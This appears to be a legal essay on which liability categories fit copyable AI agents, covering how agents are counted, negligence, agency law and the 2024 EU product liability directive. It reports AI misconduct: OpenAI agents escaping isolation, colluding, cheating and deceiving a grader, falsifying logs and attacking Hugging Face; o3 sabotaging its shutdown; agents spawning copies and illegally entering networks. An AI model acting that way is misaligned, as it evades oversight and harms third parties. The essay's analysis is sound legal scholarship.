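# Which existing legal categories fit AI agents that can be copied

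## What a copyable AI agent is, and what a liability rule has to do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world through software tools. It can search the web, send messages, write and run programs, and spend money, often for hours without a human watching. Liability law determines who must pay, or stop what they are doing, when someone is harmed. Courts and legislatures built that law around people, companies and single physical things. An AI agent does not closely resemble any of these, because its central part is a computer file. Whoever holds the file can copy it, alter it, run it a thousand times at once or delete it.

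Some legal scholars have looked for a better fit in older legal categories. In admiralty, the law of the sea, a claimant can sue a ship. Until 1846, English law made owners forfeit an object or animal that had killed someone, or its value in money. A Roman master whose slave had done harm could hand over the slave instead of paying for the harm. Animals have long had their own liability rules, and a company can own property and be sued as if it were a person. A simpler alternative to all of these is to apply the ordinary rules to the people and firms behind the agent.

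### What an agent consists of

The file holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that turn an input into an output. Whoever trains the model is its developer. Weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto a machine and connects them to other software. A survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes an agent at any given moment as the weights, θ, plus a "scaffold", Σ, which comprises instructions, memory, tools and control logic, such as scheduling rules and safety limits. What the agent does depends on both parts. An agent whose scaffold lets it read and delete emails can do damage that an agent with the same weights but read-only access cannot.

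*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, describes three of these pieces more plainly. Instructions set the agent's role and limits. Memory lets it carry facts from one step, or one day, to the next, and tools connect it to files, databases and devices. For liability, the list should also include accounts, meaning the logins, payment cards and rented servers the agent can use, because they may be the only things of value connected to the agent that a court could seize.

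An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, memory and permissions, and a deployer is whoever puts instances to work. An instance has no fixed physical location. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different parts of the world. A bailiff ordered to seize an agent would therefore not know which machine to take.

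### Copying, forking, merging, spawning, deleting

**Exact copying** costs little more than storage and an internet connection. A model with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) makes a file of roughly 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. That estimate comes from *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing where models come from. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold, but no home computer can run the model. Even a model too large to run cheaply can therefore be copied cheaply. The person making the copy also chooses how much to take. Arbel and colleagues note that a copy may carry over the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole conversation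 so far. Copying the conversation duplicates an agent in the middle of its job.

A **fork** is a copy that someone has changed, usually by training it further on new examples. Light retraining costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if it starts from the other's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged; sharing a design is not enough. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen family, told Fortune (2026) that its 460-odd published models had given rise to more than 300,000 derivatives. Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face, a website that hosts nearly three million models, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its own pages, with about 200 more added each day. Both figures overstate how many derivatives behave in new ways. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025)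 found eighteen direct descendants of one IBM model, of which five were retrained versions and thirteen only stored the same numbers less precisely to save space.

**Merging** combines two or more models into one and needs no further training. Most methods come close to taking a weighted average: if model A supplies 60 percent of the mix and model B 40 percent, then each number in the new file is

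w = 0.6 · w(A) + 0.4 · w(B).

The result has two parents, possibly from different developers, and a flaw in it may come from either.

Forks and merges leave traces in a model's weights. More than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no record of their parentage, according to a survey that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Their tool instead compares samples of the weights, and it picked the right parent for all 13 test models that had one in its reference set. It also recovered the proportions of one published merge to within about one percentage point. It cannot detect a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, and a determined forger may be able to disguise a file. Even a perfect match leads back only to the developer, because the weights don't record who is running a particular copy.

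In **spawning**, an agent starts helper instances to share its work. Each helper uses computing time and may exist for only a few minutes. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes a single assignment spreading across thousands of subagents, leaving a chain of decisions that no human can easily reconstruct. Some legal drafting already allows for spawning. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, define an AI agent to cover one that another agent has created, "including a copy of itself".

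**Deletion** is easy. Erasing an instance also erases its memory, which may be the best evidence of what went wrong, unless someone has saved it. Erasing a model's weights ends the model only if no other copy survives.

Who can do these things depends on whether the developer keeps the weights closed, selling access over a network, or publishes them.

| Operation | Closed weights | Published weights |
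|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The developer, or a thief | Anyone with enough storage |
| Forking | The developer; customers only where it sells a retraining service | Anyone who can pay for the training |
| Merging | The developer | Anyone with two compatible models |
| Spawning | Deployers and their agents, while the developer allows it | Anyone who owns or rents suitable machines, and any agent with money to rent them |
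| Deletion | Deployers can end their own instances; the developer can end all of them | Each holder can erase only the copies it controls |

The last row matters most for a court. A court can halt every authorised instance of a closed model at once by an order to its developer, but it permanently loses that power once the model is published. Published models may even come to spread without human help. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect small ones to be able to copy themselves across household devices within months. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, think the experiments prove much less.

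### Persons, things and claims

Lawyers classify everything as either a legal person or a thing. A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, including companies as well as humans. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems count as things everywhere a court or legislature has ruled on the matter. An agent therefore has no property or legal obligations, and when it causes harm, either a legal person is liable or nobody is.

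Likewise, when a dog bites someone, its owner pays the damages. Few people find this odd, since owners know that dogs bite and how to prevent it. Alexander and colleagues argue that the comparison weakens as AI systems grow less predictable, and that it leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a mismatch between how responsibility is assigned and how people think it should be. They nevertheless judged the existing classification good enough for the systems of 2025.

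To decide who is liable for an AI agent's act, a court has to connect the act to a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acted. Arbel and colleagues call that connection thin identity. They contrast it with thick identity, which distinguishes AI agents from one another by their goals. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical protocols can show that an agent existed and was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

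A claim *in personam* is against a person or company, and the winner can collect from everything the defendant owns. A claim *in rem* is against a thing, and the winner can collect only from that thing's value. The 1828 American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* was *in rem*, though nobody thought the casks had done wrong. A suit *in rem* lets a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in that property, including people who never came to court.

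Liability rules also differ in what the claimant has to prove. Under fault liability, the defendant pays only if it took less care than it should have, while under strict liability it pays regardless. A firm that tested its agents as thoroughly as any sensible firm would, but still missed a defect, would owe nothing under fault liability and the full loss under strict liability. Product liability (the law of defective goods) and agency law (the law of acting through others) largely determine which standard applies to a given defendant. Blycha and colleagues consider it still an open question whether deployers of AI agents should face strict liability, and they worry that firms with no practical way to manage or insure the exposure would stop using agents.

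Neither standard helps against a defendant who is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little property to pay what it owes. Besides leaving victims unpaid, such a defendant will spend too little on preventing large accidents, because a firm that can lose at most $3 million has no financial reason to treat a $5 million accident as worse than a $3 million one. Companies can lawfully end up in this position because limited liability means that their owners lose no more than they put in. Arbel and colleagues add that a principal may be dead, hard to find or outside the court's territory.

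### Three jobs

A liability rule has to compensate victims. It should also encourage care beforehand, by making whoever could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost pay for it. And it should stop the wrongdoer from doing the same again, which might mean an injunction or the loss of a licence for a human, or seizure or destruction for a dangerous thing.

A measure can do one of these jobs and fail at the others. An insurance fund compensates people but doesn't make anyone more careful unless premiums follow the risk. Destroying a dangerous machine stops that machine but compensates no one. Scholars also disagree about whom a rule for agents should make more careful. Arbel and colleagues want some sanctions to fall on the agent itself. They argue that a system that pursues goals will avoid losing the means to reach them, and that no human can review each of its decisions. Jack Balkin, the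 legal scholar they cite for the opposite view, thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings.

### A worked example

Developer D spends $50 million training a model and publishes its weights. Deployer P, a firm, downloads them and runs 1,000 instances, each with its own $2,000 account. P has $1 million in other assets. A flaw in the model leads 40 of the instances to wipe data and ruin devices in private homes, causing $5 million in losses.

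Meanwhile a stranger, S, has downloaded the same weights, retrained them and started running 200 altered copies. The retraining may or may not have removed the flaw. Later P is dissolved, but one of its instances keeps running and pays for its own server from its account. D could have cut the instance off if the weights had been closed, but they are open, so it can keep running without anyone's permission.

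Under present law, the accounts are P's property because an instance can't own anything. They hold a total of $2 million, which brings P's assets to $3 million and leaves P judgment-proof for the other $2 million of the $5 million loss. The 40 instances that did the damage caused an average of $125,000 each, and each had $2,000 in its account. D can't use its $50 million to cover the loss because it has already spent the money. D's remaining assets are a separate question, but the weights would sell for very little because anyone can download them for free.

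The rule's other two jobs, inducing care and stopping the harm, require looking beyond those 40 accounts. D might have caught the flaw in testing, and P might have withheld permission to delete files, so a rule that induces care has to apply to one or both of them. Stopping the harm means dealing with the 960 instances that have done nothing wrong so far but run on the same flawed weights.

A lawyer who proposes any doctrine for such a case, old or new, has four questions to answer.

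1. **What unit is liable?** It could be one instance, the 40, all 1,000, every copy of the weights including S's, or a legal person such as P or D.
2. **What property pays?** The 40 accounts hold $80,000, or 1.6 percent of the loss. All the accounts together cover 40 percent, and everything P owns covers 60.
3. **Who bears the cost in the end?** Whatever the liable property fails to cover stays with the households, unless the rule reaches D, an insurer or P's owners.
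4. **Can copying or forking escape it?** If the rule attaches to one exact file, S's retraining has already produced a different one. If it attaches to the instances that did the damage, P can delete those 40 and start 40 more from the same weights the next morning.

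## How many agents there are when one model runs many times

Before a court can hold an AI agent liable, it has to decide what counts as one agent. With people, each body is one defendant, but *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, opens with a story in which no such rule helps.

In a hypothetical case set in 2030, an assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude offers to speed up a household's internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and sends a group of small, cheap Qwen agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The household's traffic has been running through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, because an AI agent logged in with default passwords, which is a federal crime.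 According to the logs, something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections. Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

The story contains eighteen Claude agents if having a separate task and memory makes a separate agent, but one if identical weights make them the same agent. Someone who counts a team as one agent might also include the GPT-7 service and the Qwen agents in it.

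### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity links an agent's act to a human principal, so the FBI would at least know whom to question. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules requiring banks to know who their customers are. They expect principals to resist it. Even a careful user would rather not be traceable when something goes wrong, and starting another instance is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

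Thick identity sorts AI agents by their goals, so that courts can penalise the agents themselves. To show why that might be necessary, Arbel and colleagues imagine a Walmart employee who murders several people in a legal system that can punish only Walmart. The company can screen its staff but can't watch everything they do, while the employee can prevent the murders by not committing them. They compare AI agents to the employee because an agent's goals come from a mixture of training, standing instructions, requests and memories that no human fully controls.

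Anyone who penalizes an agent still has to penalize the right one. The argument for this uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna is blamed whenever either twin does wrong.

1. A goal-seeking agent refrains from a harmful act only if it expects the penalty to set back its goals by more than the act advances them.
2. Betty doesn't care about Anna, so a penalty on Anna costs Betty nothing.
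3. Betty will therefore carry on. To deter her, the law must treat the twins as two agents and punish Betty.
4. Suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will now confess to whatever Betty does, and will give Betty her savings before a court can seize them.
5. To deter twins like these, the law must treat them as one agent and punish both.

A penalty deters only if it falls on whatever shares the wrongdoer's goals. Compensation can work without identifying the wrongdoer, as in a Brazilian paternity case that Arbel and colleagues mention. A DNA test could not establish which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit to it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

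Premise 1 also limits the argument to harms the agent can foresee. In the worked example, 40 of deployer P's 1,000 instances wiped data in private homes. A penalty might have changed what they did if they saw the risk and went ahead anyway to finish their tasks, but not if a flaw kept them from recognising the harm.

### Why the count is hard

Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties. In a swarm, such as the seventeen copies, instances share weights and a purpose but have separate memories, so it is hard to say which beliefs and desires belong together. Agents built on different companies' models can cooperate just as closely, so counting by model would split up a team that acts as one. An agent can also change piece by piece, through new weights, instructions and memories, until nothing of the original remains. Some instances exist for a few minutes and others may run for years, so it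 is hard to write one rule for both. When an agent is copied, it is unclear which copy is the original, and what to do if each keeps a different part of the original's memory. Finally, nobody can yet read an agent's goals from its weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

A legislature could settle most of these questions by law, for instance by declaring that a copy counts as a new agent. It would have more trouble overcoming the limits on what can be observed. By the same reasoning as in the twins example, a law that ignores agents' goals will sometimes deter nobody, and no court could tell when that was happening.

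### Five possible units

Cullen O'Keefe, who wants AI agents to have legal duties, suggests in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025) that courts may need a doctrine for deciding when several instances of the same or similar models count as one actor. In the worked example, at least five different units could count as one actor. "Deployment" here means all the instances that one deployer runs for the same job under the same instructions.

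| Unit | What it covers in the example | Money within reach | Way to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Each of the 40 that did damage | $80,000 | Delete it and start another |
| Deployment | P's 1,000 instances | $2 million | Divide it into smaller ones |
| Weights | Every instance of the exact file, whoever runs it | $2 million, plus strangers' accounts | Retrain the file slightly |
| Line of descent | The same instances plus S's 200 altered copies | As above, plus S's accounts | Disguise the file's parentage |
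| Principal | P, with everything it runs and owns | $3 million | Dissolve the firm |

Liability for single instances gives P little reason to take care, because each account holds only a tiny fraction of the damage its instance did. The deployment is a better unit for stopping the harm, because an order against it would also halt the other 960 instances, which carry the same flaw. P could weaken liability at this level by splitting the instances into ten deployments of 100 each. If all 40 instances that did the damage were in one deployment, a claim against it would recover $200,000, or 4 percent of the loss.

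A claim against the weights would cover people who downloaded the same file and never harmed anyone, yet it would miss S, whose file is no longer identical. A claim that followed the line of descent would include S, even though S's retraining may have removed the flaw. That breadth would be useful for a safety warning, which burdens its recipients little, but unfair as a basis for payment. The principal is the richest target and the easiest to define, but it is no longer available once P dissolves.

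Any of these units may not match a group of instances that share goals. All 1,000 instances work for P, but each might pursue only its own task. A penalty on the deployment would then punish 960 instances for the acts of the other 40.

### What philosophers count

Philosophers have asked a similar question to find out what, if anything, in a language model might have a mind. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes his reasoning. Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract object that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may pass through several servers, while each server handles many conversations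 at once. He considers the virtual instance a better candidate. This is the model as it runs on a single conversation, regardless of which machines it uses. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers settles on the thread, a chain of virtual instances in which each continues the conversation from the one before.

Jonathan Birch thinks no mind persists through the conversation, because only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more passes between the steps than the transcript records. When Meta's Llama 3 70B processes the 101st word or word-piece of a text, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate internal signals from the previous hundred. Beckmann and Butlin defend counting by virtual instance, along with two new proposals that count by persona (the stable character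 a model adopts), either within one conversation or across the model as a whole. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also disagree with Birch. They think a character could plausibly have a mind even if several model instances take turns producing it.

Conversations would make poor defendants because they own nothing and can end within minutes. The debate still matters for thick identity because several of the philosophers, like Arbel and colleagues, look for coherent desires. Simon Goldstein, who belongs to both groups, concluded with Harvey Lederman that no set of beliefs and desires adequately predicts a whole model's behaviour, which counts against treating the weights as one agent. Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct answer and that people may count agents differently for different purposes.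 Courts could do the same, counting by principal when deciding who pays and by deployment when ordering an agent to stop.

That flexibility would not help with legal status, which needs a particular holder. Alexander and colleagues would consider personhood only for future systems that are advanced enough and "suitably individuated", and they note that scholars have not settled which systems, or which instances of a system, would qualify. They also distinguish status that the law creates, such as a company's, from status that the law recognises because of what its holder is, such as a human's. Copying causes more trouble for recognised status. A registrar can record which copy controls a company, but if an agent deserved recognition because of its nature, every exact copy would deserve it equally.

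### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and began working together to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack the model-hosting site Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two researchers at the evaluation group METR and one at Redwood Research.

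If we count principals, there was one actor, OpenAI, which California has since sued. If we count sets of model weights, there were probably two, because about 95 percent of the agents were instances of an unreleased research model and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. If we count instances, there were 700 attackers, or 1,200 participants if we include those that only talked.

Counting agents by how they are organised is harder. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described a sprawling hierarchy, and there is evidence for one. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another instance with the same task and a much larger computing budget. While it was active, this successor sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced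 back to it. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, but they did not always follow these rules, and some complained that others had overwritten their work.

The twins test gives no clear answer either. Some evidence favours a single agent. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, and they often described the others as peers. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task so that the group could learn something. But one agent called off such an experiment minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own result too high. Another tried to delay its sacrifice by two hours but gave in under pressure. Several of those that went ahead had first reasoned that their own chances were already close to zero. The agents' goals overlapped but were not identical, so they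 fall somewhere between the two pairs of twins. Some of the cooperation may have been habit, since OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain settings.

Even the number of instances was hard to establish. Before the investigation, people thought one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed the figure of roughly 700. To reach it, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and went through about 1,300 transcripts, most of them with the help of AI agents that made mistakes. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. The households in the worked example could not pay for such an inquiry, and P might not have kept the records.

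### Whether models treat copies as themselves

If a model regards its copies as itself, deleting one of them is a weak threat. The most recent experiment suggests that whether a model regards them this way depends on its training. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained several versions of each of five openly available models. One version learned to use "I" for its weights, another for the single running instance, and others for its model family, its goal or its preferences. The training text contained no wishes or value judgments.

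Hao and Ho then told each version about an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether that copy was the model itself. Models without the special training answered yes less than 1 percent of the time. The versions trained to identify with their weights, goal or preferences answered yes 70, 80 and 83 percent of the time, while the family version did so 39 percent of the time and the instance version never did.

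The answers about shutdown matter more for deterrence. The weights version approved its own shutdown 74 percent of the time when an identical copy would take over the work, and 18 percent when the replacement was an unrelated model. For the goal version, the figures were 95 and 52 percent. The instance version nearly always refused, whatever the replacement. If a court threatened to delete one instance, the weights version would therefore have very little to lose, while the instance version would cease to exist.

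In all of these cases, models answered multiple-choice questions about imagined situations and could not act on their answers. If the pattern holds for real agents, whoever can retrain a model can change which penalties work on it. Stranger S could do so after a court had settled on a unit.

In earlier behavioural experiments from 2025, which Arbel and colleagues cite, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more after the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, although the more dramatic wording may account for part of the effect. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) showed that models can often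 identify the family of the model they are dealing with, most reliably when it is their own, and may adjust their behaviour accordingly. Recognising a model from the same family makes cooperation easier, but it is not evidence of concern for what happens to that model.

### What an agent ID can show

Thin identity is a more practical goal, and software firms already sell systems that give each agent its own login and track it from creation to retirement. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for AI systems in 2024. Blycha and colleagues go further. They want a public registry that ties every AI system to one or more identified legal persons, and they want software to check legal limits each time the agent acts. Since they count copies as agents, a spawned helper would also need a registered owner.

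In the worked example, such a registry would show that the 40 faulty instances belonged to P and not to S, which is most of what the households need to sue. But S has no reason to register unless banks, websites and server companies turn unregistered agents away. The instance that outlives P would also still have a valid entry, pointing to a firm that no longer exists. Blycha and colleagues add that a technical permission doesn't establish that anyone had the legal authority to grant it.

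The Hugging Face agents ran into a similar limit. After one of them accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages. A signature proved that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not who that holder was beyond the name it had first claimed. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

An ID also doesn't show what an agent's goals are. A thousand agents, each with a valid ID, may be working together toward the same goal. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company run by AI agents. They expect agents with shared goals to group themselves into these companies.

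### The case for not counting

If the law need only divide rights and duties among humans, as Balkin holds, most of this counting is unnecessary. Balkin starts from the fact that the law doesn't treat AI agents as having rights or responsibilities (*The Path of Robotics Law*, 2015, as quoted by Arbel and colleagues). The worked example gives this view some support, because the households' loss is the same whether one agent or 40 did the damage, and developer D and P can take the same precautions in either case.

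Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argued in 2025 that technical and commercial systems already constrain agents, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy the agents. Maarten Herbosch thought that agents needed to consult humans too often for legal personhood to be attractive. Arbel and colleagues reply that Herbosch's point is already out of date, and the Hugging Face agents support this, since many of them ran for days on their own.

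The same incident weakens the claim that competent agents will refrain from harm if the law penalises it. The agents believed that a grader would disqualify them for cheating, and they responded by looking for ways to deceive the grader. Agents may also respond to legal penalties by hiding what they do, and a court would be less likely to notice than the firm that runs them.

O'Keefe points out a problem for Balkin's side, which is that an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one. To treat P like an employer, a court would first have to find that an agent had breached a duty. O'Keefe would solve this by giving agents duties without rights, but the court would then have to decide which agent breached them. A legislature could avoid the problem by making D and P liable for their own carelessness, or for the harm regardless of care. Whether that is enough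 depends on how well D and P can control their agents at a reasonable cost. If they can control them well enough, the only counting a court has to do is the factual task of separating P's instances from S's.

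## Liability of the people and firms behind an agent

When software harms someone, the victim sues a person or a company. The claim may rest on negligence, an employer's liability for its staff, or product liability, and none of these requires a court to treat the software as a defendant. Anyone who proposes an older category for AI agents has to show that it would work better than these existing claims.

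### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and that this caused their loss. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < p × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose deployer P could have prevented the damage in the worked example by having a human approve every deletion, and that without this check there was a one-in-ten chance of losing $5 million. The expected loss was $500,000. P was careless if the check would have cost $100,000, but not if it would have cost $600,000, and in that case the households would recover nothing from P in negligence.

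Testing by developer D has a larger benefit, because a test that finds a flaw in the weights protects people from every copy. Testing that would be too expensive to justify for one firm with 1,000 instances may therefore be justified for a developer whose weights thousands of firms will run.

Proving the case is harder, because the households would have to find out what D had tested for and whether the flaw or P's instructions led the agents to wipe data. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that many scholars exaggerate when they conclude that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for tort law, the law of civil wrongs. He argues that AI systems mostly resemble ordinary products, and that courts have already dealt with uncertain causation in medical malpractice, where it can be unclear whether better treatment would have cured the patient. He would adjust the existing rules mainly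 for very complex systems and for those whose benefits go largely to outsiders. In the second case, a firm that pays for all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit may give up a system worth having.

Herbosch also separates victims who chose to use an AI system, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from those who had no say, such as a patient whose hospital uses AI without telling them. Only the driver can weigh the risk beforehand. If the households hired P, they fall in between, since they chose the service but could not have inspected the weights.

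Some wrongs, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and an AI agent may have no intentions that a court would recognise. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* discusses an answer by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Ayres and Balkin say the law can either ascribe an intention to the program or apply a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. In both cases the duty falls on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program. A court would consider whether a reasonable firm would have run this program with these permissions, and would not have to look for intent in 40 instances of P.

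### Why an "AI agent" is not an agent in law

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). If AI agents counted as employees, P would owe the households $5 million no matter how careful it had been.

In law, agency is a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act for the principal, under the principal's control and with a duty of loyalty. Adrian McCullagh therefore considers "AI agent" a technological label with no accurate legal meaning, according to the summary of his argument in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). Software cannot assent to anything, owe loyalty, hold property or bear responsibility. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also hold that liability must rest with a human or a company,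 according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). But they reject the view that AI systems are mere tools. They would match the rule to how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is, with rules ranging from ordinary fault liability to strict liability or outright prohibition.

Gervais and Nay accept that AI systems are not legal persons but still want to apply agency law to them. They argue that courts can treat the systems as "non-personal agents" and attribute the systems' conduct to a human principal through *respondeat superior* and similar doctrines. Their best evidence comes from contract law, where American statutes recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" even when no human reviews the deal, because the decision to deploy the system supplies the intention. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require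 intent, even though companies, like AI systems, have no minds.

The contract analogy works well for an agent that orders the wrong goods. It is less convincing for an agent that wipes data, because legislatures wrote those statutes for contracts, and *respondeat superior* requires the employee to have committed a wrong first, a gap that O'Keefe identified. The disagreement matters only when P was careful, because a careless P is liable on both views. On McCullagh's view, a careful P would normally owe nothing in negligence, while on Gervais and Nay's, it could owe the full loss.

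### Design defects and manufacturing defects

In a product liability case, the court examines the product rather than the defendant's conduct, which is the focus in a negligence case. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of the American rules, distinguishes two main kinds of defect, besides missing warnings. An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like one cracked bottle in a sound batch, and the maker is liable regardless of care. A product has a design defect, shared by every item built to that design, if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous.

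Product liability therefore already has a way of dealing with copies. Someone who proves that one car has a badly designed fuel tank has proved most of what a claim about any other car of that model would require, without having to decide how to count the cars.

Computers copy weights exactly, so few copies of a model have manufacturing defects in the usual sense. A copy might still be defective if the download is damaged or somebody compresses the file too far. Nearly all flaws are shared by every copy of a type, but an agent has several parts, and each may be of a different type and have a different maker.

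| Where the fault lies | Copies affected in the example | Who made the faulty part |
|---|---|---|
| The published weights | P's 1,000, anyone else's, and S's 200 unless retraining removed the flaw | D |
| The instructions and permissions | P's 1,000 | P |
| The retraining | S's 200 | S |
| One damaged file | The instances that run on it | Whoever made that copy |

Herbosch concedes that the distinction between design and manufacturing "does not map neatly onto AI", and argues for classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help the households, who would no longer have to describe a better design for weights that nobody chose individually. But manufacturing defects would then no longer be limited to single items, because bad data affects every copy. A court would also have to decide what intended design the weights had departed from. If the intended design is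 a model that does no harm, every harmful act reveals a manufacturing defect, and D is strictly liable for all of them.

Gervais and Nay explain that American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, so claimants mostly could not use strict liability and had to prove a specific human error. Courts are changing this case by case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful death suit against a chatbot company, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims about the chatbot's design to go ahead.

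### The EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, no. 2024/2853) makes software a product in European Union law. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Each member state must pass its own law to implement it. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

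Products already on the market when the new rules take effect remain under the 1985 rules. This is easy to apply to a kettle, but harder to apply to a model that people keep downloading. If the model itself is the product, one published in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even for copies downloaded later. If each download is a separate product, a copy downloaded in January 2027 falls under the new rules. The directive's definitions don't clearly settle which reading is right.

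The directive treats developers of software, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers, whether the customer installs the software or accesses it over a network. D might argue that the weights are a file of numbers and therefore mere information, which is not a product. The households could reply that the weights are a component of P's agents, since components can be intangible. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

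P is probably a manufacturer as well, because the definition includes firms that develop a product for their own use, and P assembled its agents from D's weights and its own instructions. In Januschewsky's view, a firm that merely uses a finished tool, such as a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, does not become a manufacturer. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand does become one, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

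**Free software.** The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but it still covers products that a business gives away in the course of its trade. D spent $50 million on training, and if it published the weights to attract paying customers, it will struggle to claim the exemption. A university or charity would have a better chance. When the exemption applies, whoever builds the free component into a commercial product is liable instead, which in the example means P alone.

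Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. This fits losses in private homes well, with some exceptions. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old rule that claimants bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. A laptop used for both work and leisure is covered, but files used even partly for work are not, nor are files the owner can restore from a backup at no cost. Purely financial losses are also excluded. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents make. The directive would not help those customers, though other national rules might.

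Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this considerably easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in a form the claimant can understand. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, which reasonably describes an agent that deletes a family's photographs while doing an unrelated job. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

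These rules shift some of the cost of investigation, which was high in the Hugging Face incident, onto the defendant. They also give P a reason to keep records, although P must disclose only the evidence it still has. A firm that deletes its instances after each job may have little to disclose. If another law required the firm to build in logging, the absence of logs counts against it.

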